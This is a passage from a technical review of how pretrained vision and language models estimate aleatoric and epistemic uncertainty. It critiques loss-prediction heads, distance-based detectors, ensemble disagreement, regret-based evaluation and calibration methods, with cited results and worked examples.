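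The R-AUROC measures total uncertainty, which Kirchhof and colleagues say depends on both an image's ambiguity and its distance from the pretraining data. In a separate experiment, they checked whether each score was higher on the new datasets than on ImageNet. Scores based on class entropy or vector length did well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the length of InfoNCE vectors, while loss prediction and most of the distributional encoders did worse. They conclude that loss prediction and distributional encoders estimate aleatoric uncertainty and that vector length estimates epistemic uncertainty.

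The contrast shows that the scores respond to different things. But a score that predicts errors within a dataset and fails to detect new datasets isn't necessarily purely aleatoric. It may respond to errors caused by the model's limitations on familiar kinds of image.

### Training a head to rank losses

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, scaled up loss prediction. In the earlier version, the classifier and the uncertainty network (the "head") trained together and their gradients interfered, which made the encoder worse. The new version keeps the encoder fixed:

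1. Take a vision transformer that has already learned to classify ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.
2. Freeze the encoder and classifier, and store the vector of every training image, including randomly cropped versions.
3. Compute the classifier's cross-entropy loss on each stored vector.
4. Train a head with two hidden layers to give images with a higher loss a higher score.
5. Apply the encoder and head to new datasets without further training.

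If image 1 has a higher loss than image 2, and the head gives them scores of u₁ and u₂, the penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − (u₁ − u₂))

The penalty disappears once u₁ is at least 0.1 higher than u₂. Only the order of the losses matters, so the score has no fixed scale and is not a probability. Storing the vectors made training about 180 times faster, so a head for a large transformer took under two and a half hours on one graphics processor instead of 18 days.

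The table shows how well the head predicted misplaced vectors, compared with the entropy of the original classifier's 21,000 class probabilities.

| Dataset | Head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (pretraining) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (common objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| Birds | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Online products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
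| Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| House numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The two columns are close in every row. Kirchhof and colleagues infer that the head works on roughly the subjects that ImageNet-21k covers. The similarity also suggests that the head has learned a compact version of the classifier's total uncertainty.

### Three tests of what the score measures

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the score reflects aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. They first compared it with new human labels for the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images. Annotators had given some images several labels or none, and the head's score distinguished these from single-label images with an AUROC of 0.701. ImageNet-21k covers all of these classes, so the images were of familiar kinds, and the result is reasonable evidence that the score responds to ambiguity. However, an image may have several labels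 because it clearly shows several objects.

They then damaged images of birds, cars and products by blurring them, adding noise, covering parts with grey boxes, or zooming in. The score rose with the amount of damage in every case. Pretraining had included zoomed images but none of the other kinds of damage, so most of the damaged images were less familiar as well as less informative.

The last test, meant to rule out an effect of unfamiliarity on the score, compared scores on pretraining images with scores on images from unseen datasets. The AUROC was 0.503, almost exactly chance. If unfamiliarity really has no effect, the rise in scores with blur and noise is much better evidence that the score measures aleatoric uncertainty.

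But an AUROC of 0.503 could have other causes. The unseen datasets may have contained clearer pictures, and their lower ambiguity could have offset their unfamiliarity. The images may also have been fairly familiar, since a dataset can be new to the encoder while its subjects are not. Vector length did distinguish ImageNet from other datasets in the URL experiment, but that encoder had trained on only 1,000 classes. Running a known detector of unfamiliarity on the images the head scored would show whether they were unfamiliar to the encoder.

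The training target is another reason for doubt, because cross-entropy combines reducible and irreducible loss. A blurred photograph of a dog and a clear one of a breed the classifier hasn't learned can have the same loss, so training doesn't push the head to score them differently. The losses were measured on the classifier's own training images, so the share due to lack of data is probably smaller than on new images. That moves the target towards aleatoric uncertainty but doesn't make it purely aleatoric.

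Kirchhof's thesis describes epistemic uncertainty as only vaguely defined and proposes replacing the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" with specific losses. Aleatoric uncertainty in classification would then be the cross-entropy that remains after the classifier is trained. The head estimates something close to this, which this report calls total uncertainty.

On house numbers, the head's R-AUROC was 0.495, close to chance, even though the encoder misplaced some of the images. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that telling digits apart is too specialised a task for a general score to account for. If most errors occurred because the encoder had never learned to distinguish digits, a purely aleatoric score would miss them. But it should still have identified digits too blurred to read, if those caused many of the errors. The result therefore fits both an aleatoric score and a score that stops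 working on unfamiliar subjects.

### Whether ignoring unfamiliarity is enough

Kirchhof and colleagues want a score that doesn't depend on how unfamiliar an image is because they expect people to use it on new datasets, where every image could have high epistemic uncertainty that would hide differences in ambiguity. In their retrieval experiment on pet photographs, the nearest neighbour belonged to the wrong breed 22.8% of the time. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries in each class lowered this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of the images being searched lowered it to 16.3%. Kirchhof adds that people choosing which images to label could use the score to avoid those that would stay ambiguous however much the model was trained.

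A score that doesn't change with unfamiliarity passes half of a separation test, but so would a score that gave every image the same value. Passing the whole test requires a second estimate that rises with unfamiliarity but not with ambiguity, and a more controlled change than switching datasets, such as retraining the encoder, classifier and head without most pictures of one breed.

Ignoring unfamiliarity is also a practical problem, because an aleatoric estimate can itself be wrong on unfamiliar images. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to satellite and aerial photographs. These often contain several types of land, so the researchers changed the nearest-neighbour test to measure how many labels two images share. Heads trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs gave unreliable scores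 on these images. Heads trained on satellite or aerial images worked on unseen regions and tasks, most reliably when the new images showed a similar amount of ground per pixel to the training images.

Kondylatos and colleagues found that the ImageNet encoders' vectors transferred about as well as the other encoders' did, so the failure came from the heads. Someone using an ImageNet head would get a score for every satellite image but no warning that the scores were no longer informative. A measure of how unfamiliar the images are could provide that warning.

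### Distance from familiar features

Researchers usually measure how unfamiliar an image is by comparing its feature vector from an encoder with those of a set of reference images. The image counts as unfamiliar if its vector is far from theirs or in a region where they are sparse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a reason to treat unfamiliarity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Adding similar inputs to the training set should reduce epistemic uncertainty about an input, and it also reduces the distance from that input to the nearest training data.

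The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice. It measures how far a vector z is from the mean μ of the reference vectors, relative to how much they vary in that direction:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A vector 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a squared distance of 1, and one 2 units from the mean along the second has a squared distance of 16.

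If the reference images have class labels, researchers often compute the distance to the nearest class mean instead. This can make ambiguous images look unfamiliar. For example, suppose a single feature averages −3 for cats and +3 for dogs, with a variance of 1 in each class, and the two classes are equally common. An image halfway between the means has a squared distance of 9 from either one, so it looks very unusual even if the reference set contains many such images. Without labels, the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 10, so the same image has a distance of 0 and looks perfectly typical, whether or not the reference set contains anything like it.

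An accurate density estimate would solve both problems, because it would be high at the midpoint only if many reference images were there. But density is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes density estimates as unreliable for features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and uses the angle to the nearest class mean instead.

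### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

Distances between features are useful only if the encoder gives unfamiliar images unusual features. Suppose an encoder learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears and discarded everything else. The features of a fox with catlike ears would fall among those of cats, where the density is high. In this failure, called feature collapse, the encoder maps different inputs to the same features, and no method that uses only the features can separate them again.

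One remedy is to train the encoder h so that the distances between features roughly match the distances between inputs:

K₁ |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |h(x₁) − h(x₂)| ≤ K₂ |x₁ − x₂|

A bi-Lipschitz constraint sets lower and upper bounds on how much a network's features change when its input changes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the lower bound keeps different inputs apart, while the upper bound prevents small input changes from causing large feature changes. Developers can encourage both by penalising the network when its output changes too quickly or too slowly with its input. Spectral normalisation, which takes less compute, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It works with residual layers, which add a correction to their input.

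A residual layer computes x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times as much as x, with c below 1, the layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. For c = 0.5, one layer keeps at least half the distance. Ten layers are guaranteed to keep only 0.5¹⁰ of it, about a thousandth, and could stretch it by a factor of up to about 58. The guarantee therefore becomes weak in deep networks unless c is small, and a small c limits what each layer can learn.

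Other parts of a network can break the upper bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales features, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about twelve in trained networks, and extended spectral normalisation to cover this step. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, an ordinary classifier was certain everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. The constrained network was correctly confident only near the training data.

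*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that it is hard to choose which distance between inputs to preserve. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than adding a small tumour changes those of a scan. Pretraining makes the choice harder. An encoder that has learned to ignore colour might give a blue strawberry the same features as a red one, and a constraint that forced it to keep the difference would work against the pretraining objective.

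### Results from self-supervised encoders

Large encoders trained without labels seem to preserve many useful distinctions even with no such constraint. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested 59 model-task combinations in vision and language, using frozen models and unlabeled reference data.

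One of their two detectors is the Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the reference vectors to learn how their density changes from place to place. It then computes

T(z) = |s(z)|² / κ(z)

where s is the slope of the log density and κ measures how sharply the log density curves downwards. For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, T is |z|²/d. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all samples have a squared length close to 1,000, so their T is close to 1. The centre has the highest density of all, but T is 0 there because samples almost never fall near it. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose T is unusual compared with the reference set. This avoids relying on density alone, which can be higher for strange inputs than for familiar ones.

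ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 on a large DINOv3 encoder, with CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. This is close to the results of earlier methods that retrained the encoder with labels. For older and smaller models, the better detector depended on the dataset, but the difference between detectors became negligible as the models grew. Barkley and colleagues therefore conclude that the quality of the features matters more than the choice of detector.

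This is good evidence that feature collapse need not prevent modern encoders from detecting unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence that they represent epistemic uncertainty. The detectors measure how much an image differs from the reference set, which can be much smaller than the encoder's training data. DINOv3 may have learned to represent the objects in CIFAR-10 very well, but a detector with CIFAR-100 as its reference set should still flag them. That flag is a useful sign of missing knowledge in a classifier that has seen only CIFAR-100, but not in the encoder itself.

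The benchmarks also compare one dataset with another and do not vary ambiguity while holding familiarity fixed, so they are not separation tests.

Attempts to improve on simple distances have had mixed success. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix, which improved detection on features from the first DINO but can worsen it when the features cluster poorly. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) puts a Bayesian classifier on top of frozen DINOv3 features. Its epistemic term lowers the classifier's confidence on unusual features, and the experiments flag images whose most likely class has a low probability. This improved detection of unfamiliar datasets, but ambiguous images also have a low top probability, so the score mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.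 The paper calls the result only indirect evidence that the epistemic term is informative.

### FUSE: combining an encoder score with varied answers

Zhang and Carlone's FUSE is designed for models that answer questions about images. It combines a score from the encoder with a score from the model's answers into a single number that should be higher when the answer is likely to be wrong.

For the encoder-level score, FUSE adds a Gaussian process to a frozen CLIP encoder. This gives the image and the question each a mean vector and a covariance matrix. A larger spread raises or lowers m₀, an initial estimate of uncertainty, according to a relationship fitted on 500 held-out questions. For the response-level score, the model answers the same question 50 times. FUSE takes a hidden-state vector from each answer, gives improbable answers more weight, and computes the volume that the vectors span.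 From this volume it derives a second estimate, E. By Bayes' rule, the combined estimate is the weighted average

(m₀ / σ₀² + E n² / τ²) / (1 / σ₀² + n² / τ²)

where n is the number of answers, σ₀² is the variance of the initial estimate, and τ² is the sampling variance of the logarithm of the volume.

Zhang and Carlone tested FUSE with the model LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of questions, including OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and AdVQA, which is deliberately difficult. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. UMPIRE, the strongest earlier method they tested, also measures how varied the answers are.

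| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Encoder-level score alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Response-level score alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

FUSE did best on all three by a small margin, and its score was slightly better calibrated than UMPIRE's. But the encoder-level score alone was far below chance, meaning it was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. On OKVQA, reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.770, higher than FUSE's.

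The formula suggests that the encoder has little influence on the combined score. With 50 answers and this model's 5,120-dimensional hidden states, τ/n is about 0.003. The encoder-level estimate would have equal weight only if σ₀ were also about 0.003. Questions with identical answers should differ from those with scattered answers by far more than that, so the answers should almost entirely determine the combined score. Some of FUSE's improvement over the response-level score may therefore come from other steps, such as its correction for the weights of the answers.

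The label "epistemic" for the variety among answers is doubtful for the reason given earlier. The label "aleatoric" for the encoder-level score is also doubtful, because the variance of a Gaussian process normally grows with distance from its training points, as an epistemic estimate should.

Variation among answers doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently. In one of Zhang and Carlone's examples, the question was how many calories a meal contained. All five answers shown were 1,000, but the expected answer was 950, and FUSE gave an uncertainty of only 0.10.

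## Disagreement between pretrained models

If models make different mistakes, comparing them might reveal a mistake that one of them makes consistently. Researchers therefore usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within a deep ensemble, whose members have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. But the members can also agree on a wrong answer. This is more likely when they are pretrained, because pretraining is so expensive that they often share most or all of it.

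### Errors that every member shares

Let f be the true average outcome for an input, f_i the prediction of network i, and f̄ the average of the networks' predictions. The networks' average squared error is then

average of (f_i − f)² = average of (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − f)²

The first term on the right is the disagreement, and the second is the squared error of the average prediction, or squared bias. Suppose the true average is 10 and three networks predict 6.9, 7 and 7.1. The disagreement is 0.007 and the squared bias is 9, so the disagreement is less than a thousandth of the total.

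Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, argue that the rest ends up in the aleatoric estimate. Each network in such an ensemble usually predicts a variance as well as a mean, and the best variance includes the network's squared error, as it does for a decoder that predicts pixel variances. If the outcomes in the example scatter around 10 with a variance of 1, each network should learn a variance of about 10. The ensemble's estimates are then 10 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.007 for epistemic uncertainty, although the true aleatoric part is 1 and a better model could remove the other 9.

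Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and varies slowly with a lot of noise on the right. The ensemble failed to learn the oscillations, so on the left its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. A network flexible enough to represent the true curve can still have this problem, because the data are limited and regularisation favours simpler fits.

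Disagreement also misses part of the variance. All the networks in a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their differences reflect the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the effect of drawing another sample. Fitting a straight line by least squares is an extreme case, because every starting point leads to the same line. The disagreement is therefore zero even with five data points, although five other points would have given a different line. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 freshly drawn datasets, the predictions varied more than an ensemble of ten had indicated. Ensembles whose members trained on different resamples of one dataset also underestimated the variance. The researchers advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty.

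### How strongly the two estimates correlate

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), compared nineteen uncertainty methods, using pretrained networks for their ImageNet experiments. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, produce several plausible predictions for each image. The researchers split the entropy of these predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts in the usual way and found that the two parts mostly ranked the images similarly. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

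Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models learn less about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a version of the Mahalanobis distance. The distance was the best method for detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, as an epistemic estimate should be. However, they had fitted it to corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

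Correlation alone does not show that a method has failed. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that if a model has learned least about the most ambiguous images, even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties will be correlated. The paper therefore uses separation tests.

### Varying label noise and dataset size

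De Jong and colleagues first train the same kind of model on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the dataset grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. In a second experiment, they keep the images but randomly change the labels of a growing share of them. This should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty roughly the same. In both experiments, they use the fall in accuracy to measure how much uncertainty the smaller dataset or the changed labels have added.

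The researchers then compute four correlations between the estimates and the fall in accuracy. Their score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, is

¼ × ( |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, scarcity) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, scarcity)| + |r(epistemic, noise)| )

where r is the correlation, "noise" refers to the experiment with changed labels and "scarcity" to the one with smaller datasets. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. A model that reports its total uncertainty under both names can have four correlations of 1, which gives a score of 0.5. Two estimates that are unrelated to anything also score 0.5.

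The table shows the four terms for three ensembles. Zero is best in every row.

| Term | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate should follow noise | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Epistemic estimate should follow scarcity | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| Aleatoric estimate should ignore scarcity | 0.947 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
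| Epistemic estimate should ignore noise | 0.015 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Score | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both parts of the test, while the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate of the ensemble trained from scratch was lowest when data were scarcest, whereas an estimate of total uncertainty should be highest then. Networks trained on little data can fit it exactly and become overconfident.

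The last column is the most relevant to pretrained models. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and the score was slightly worse than reporting total uncertainty twice would give. The paper's text gives the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the scarcity of data as 0.985, not 0.904. By either figure, each estimate responded strongly to the change that should have affected only the other, and de Jong and colleagues describe the two kinds of uncertainty as almost fully conflated.

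The three copies came from the same pretrained network, so at the start of fine-tuning they all lacked whatever that network had failed to learn. This probably explains part of the result, but pretraining may also change the estimates in other ways. Fine-tuning three separately pretrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from shared pretraining.

These results have further limits. A correlation ignores the size of a change, so an estimate that changes only slightly but exactly follows accuracy counts as a complete failure. The ImageNet result comes from one run with four dataset sizes and four noise levels. Label noise can also raise true epistemic uncertainty. If a learner estimates a probability p from n labels, the variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which is zero when the labels always agree and largest when they split evenly. A good epistemic estimate might therefore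 rise a little with noise.

In a separate experiment, de Jong and colleagues left one class out of the training data and tried to detect its images. For deep ensembles trained on the other CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 0.701 with the epistemic estimate and 0.689 with the aleatoric one. The aleatoric estimate detected the unfamiliar class almost as well, although it should not respond to unfamiliarity at all.

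### Visible and invisible epistemic loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the reducible loss of language models an ensemble can detect. They combine the models' predictions by averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If E is the irreducible loss, then

average loss of the models − E = (average loss of the models − loss of the combined prediction) + (loss of the combined prediction − E)

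The first part on the right is the spread, which is zero when the models agree. It depends only on their predictions, so researchers can compute it without knowing the right answers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of the epistemic loss. The second part is the loss that remains after combining the models, which researchers can't compute from the models' predictions alone.

Suppose the next word is always "yes", and two models give it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.66 bits, all of it epistemic because the outcome isn't random. The normalized geometric mean of their predictions gives "yes" a probability of 2/3, with a loss of 0.58 bits, so the models' disagreement reveals only 0.08 bits of the epistemic loss. The usual entropy decomposition gives almost the same epistemic estimate, 0.07 bits, but counts another 0.86 bits as aleatoric. If both models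 had given "yes" a probability of 0.5, their disagreement would have revealed none of the 1 bit of epistemic loss.

The researchers measured both parts on web text from August 2026, too recent for most of the models to have trained on. They compared models trained with different random seeds for most of the public model families from their retest of linear probes, but for Qwen they paired models of similar size from two generations. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time.

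Both parts shrank as a power of the number of parameters N. The spread was proportional to N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, and the invisible loss to N^−α, with α between 0.17 and 0.33.

| Family | Exponent for spread | Exponent for invisible loss | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12% to 23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10% to 20%) |
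| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11% to 23%) |
| Qwen | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17% to 42%) |
| Delphi | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11% to 25%) |
| Byte-level models | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11% to 14%) |

For Qwen, these exponents mean that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 24% less spread and 47% less invisible loss, so the visible share of the epistemic loss grows with size. But according to the projections, most of the epistemic loss would still be invisible in models with a trillion parameters, far beyond the sizes used for the fits.

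The ranges in the last column show how much the result depends on E, the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the value that best fitted the losses of all the public families, 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Values from 0.260 to 0.334 were also plausible. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any tested model had achieved, since E can't be higher than that. A higher E leaves less reducible loss, so the visible share looks larger. The spread doesn't depend on E, so neither do its exponents.

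The visible share also grew overall with size when the researchers measured it a second way. They used a stronger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities, so they didn't need to estimate E. But the result depended on which stronger model they chose, and any mistakes that model had in common with the ensemble would not count as errors.

The spread has some properties of a good epistemic estimate. It beat entropy and linear probes in the retest, and it could be several times higher on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas. But in the byte-level models, it changed little with more training data after about 25 bytes per parameter. This fits the argument that disagreement between seeds mainly reflects the randomness of training. The experiments also did not vary the randomness of the text while holding the models' knowledge fixed, so they don't show whether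 the spread is unaffected by aleatoric uncertainty.

Forcing the models to disagree did not help. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded diversity during training, the spread increased, but each model's predictions became worse by nearly as much. The larger spread revealed more epistemic loss mainly because the individual models had more of it.

### Sharing the first part of training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers may instead train one model part of the way and then continue training several copies on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much disagreement this loses, using their byte-level models. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of the spread lost, compared with independent training, is approximately

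0.857 × s^0.445

| Share of training in common | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

Sharing the early part of training reduces the spread most, with the first tenth alone removing almost a third of it. The formula comes from small models and one training budget, and nobody has checked it on large language models.

Many methods share even more between ensemble members. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained model and trains small additions to its weight matrices, called adapters, so an ensemble can consist of one large model with several sets of adapters. In the byte-level experiments, LoRA ensembles built on a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained copies from the same checkpoint. According to the formula, those copies had only about 30% of the spread of independent models, so the LoRA ensembles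 would have roughly 8% to 15%. Adapters with more trainable weights made each model more accurate, but even large ones kept less than half the spread of the fully trained copies.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that methods that approximate uncertainty around a single trained solution have the same limitation. BayesVLM is an example, because it considers alternative weights only for CLIP's final layers.

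### Epistemic collapse in large models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives another reason why disagreement can be too small. Suppose we average the predictions within each of several groups of networks, then measure the disagreement between the averages. If individual predictions are independent with a variance of 0.04, the averages of groups of ten have a variance of 0.004. As the groups grow, the disagreement between them goes to zero, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before and may all be wrong.

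Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data, and their disagreement was a slightly worse way to detect these photographs.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble because it averages over many internal units that would disagree if they made predictions separately. If so, ensembles of wide networks should disagree less than ensembles of narrow ones. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement did fall as width increased, both on digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy on digits stayed about the same. However, disagreement was slightly better at detecting clothing in the wider networks. This suggests that disagreement can collapse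 in size and still be useful for comparing inputs.

The language models fit part of this account because, like Kirsch's digit networks, they disagree less as they grow. But the digit networks didn't become more accurate, while the larger language models also had lower loss, and their invisible loss fell faster than their disagreement. As groups of networks grow without limit, the visible share of the error between groups goes to zero, whereas the visible share appears to grow in the language models. Falling disagreement in larger language models therefore at least partly reflects that they have learned more, and it doesn't show by itself that more of their ignorance is invisible.

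Kirsch also tried to recover the lost disagreement from single networks. In one experiment, an algorithm selected ten subsets of the weights in a wide digit classifier, each able to classify the training digits. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This shows a single network can contain varied solutions, but as Kirsch acknowledges, it doesn't prove that averaging over them causes the collapse.

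For pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks normally average their features over all positions in an image before choosing a class. Kirsch skipped the averaging, obtained a separate prediction for each region, and measured how much the predictions differed. For one family of networks, rejecting images with high disagreement left more accurate predictions than rejecting those with high entropy, but calibration was worse. Kirsch calls the overall results mixed. The disagreement may partly measure the content of the image, because predictions would also differ between regions of a photograph with a clear dog on the left and a clear cat on the right, whatever the network had learned.

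Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, measure how far a model's prediction moves when they fine-tune it on a made-up label for the test input. For a Bayesian learner, the variance of the probability of a label is

P(label) × [ P(label after training on it) − P(label) ]

This formula has the same form as the one for training on pairs of answers, with a training step in place of a real first answer. Suppose two equally plausible models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Observing "yes" makes the first model nine times as plausible as the second, which raises the average by 0.32, to 0.82. The formula multiplies the original average by this increase, and the result, 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, is the variance between the two models. In many of the experiments, the method did about as well as the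 best existing methods. But it assumes that one of the plausible models is right, so it misses errors that they all share.

### Scoring estimates by regret

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an epistemic estimate directly by comparing it with the model's actual reducible loss. The paper calls the reducible loss on an input the model's regret.

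Suppose 60% of annotators say that a picture shows a cat and 40% say it shows a dog. The best prediction is 60% cat, with an expected loss of 0.97 bits. A model that predicts 90% cat has an expected loss of 1.42 bits, so its regret is 0.45 bits. If every network in an ensemble predicts 90% cat, the disagreement is zero but the regret is still 0.45 bits, because regret includes errors that the networks share and disagreement doesn't measure them.

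The researchers score an estimate by rejecting the inputs with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty and measuring the average regret on the rest. They repeat this for every possible share of rejected inputs and average the results. They rescale the score so that the best possible ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets with repeated human labels. On CIFAR-10H, ranking the methods by regret gave a very different order from ranking them by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The rank correlation was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. The regret ranking also had a correlation of only 0.18 with a ranking by performance in active learning, the task of choosing which inputs to label next. Doing well on either of these common tests is therefore weak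 evidence that a method can find a model's reducible errors.

Choosing which images to label is a different problem from finding errors. On one group of eight datasets, selecting the images with the highest true regret was no better than selecting at random, and often worse. A new label is most useful if it improves predictions on many other images, and an image with a large error may be too unusual for its label to do that.

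Regret also affects how the high correlations in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues should be interpreted. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret had a correlation of 0.87, so a correlation of 0.78 between two estimates could be correct on some datasets. The estimated limit for ImageNet was much lower, however.

A better test is whether using both estimates works better than using one. Paplhám and colleagues prove that someone who wants to limit both total loss and regret should reject inputs according to a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On two datasets where total loss and regret ranked the images differently, they compared each method's best weighted sum of its two estimates with its best single estimate. For the median method, the sum was only 4% closer to the ideal result on one dataset and 9% closer on the other. This is stronger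 evidence than correlation that current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly, but few datasets allow the comparison.

Computing regret requires more than one label per input, for the same reason that training a model to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty does. With squared error and yes-or-no labels, two labels per input are enough to estimate the average regret. If a model predicts q and the true probability is p, the regret is (q − p)², which is also the expected value of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) for two independent labels y₁ and y₂. The product for a single image is very noisy, so ranking individual images by regret takes many labels for each one.

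### Calibrating the two parts together

Developers often correct an ensemble with temperature scaling, which makes all of its predictions more or less confident by a single factor. This cannot help if the ensemble reports too much aleatoric and too little epistemic uncertainty. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two factors instead. If f_m is the vector of scores that network m gives the classes before converting them to probabilities, and f̄ is the average over the networks, the corrected scores are

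[ f̄ + c₂ (f_m − f̄) ] / c₁

A larger c₁ makes every network less confident, and a larger c₂ moves the networks' predictions further apart. The method tests many pairs of values and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples.

For a yes-or-no question, f_m can be the logarithm of the odds of "yes". Suppose two networks give 3 and 1 for one input, and both give 2 for another. With c₁ = 1, raising c₂ from 1 to 2 changes the first pair to 4 and 0, which lowers the average probability from 0.84 to 0.74. The second pair stays at 2, with a probability of 0.88, because the correction reduces confidence only where the networks disagree.

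Heiss and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers made by fine-tuning language models with 17 to 770 million parameters. It lowered the loss by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods, and a corrected ensemble of five models often did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty.

Heiss and colleagues also compared ensembles trained on 10% and 100% of each dataset. With fifty models, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks when the training set grew, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. De Jong and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the aleatoric estimates of their ensembles and did not find it. The results may differ because Heiss and colleagues selected models from several pretrained families, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, so their models did not all share the same pretraining. They did not run the other half of the test, in which label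 noise changes and the amount of data stays the same.

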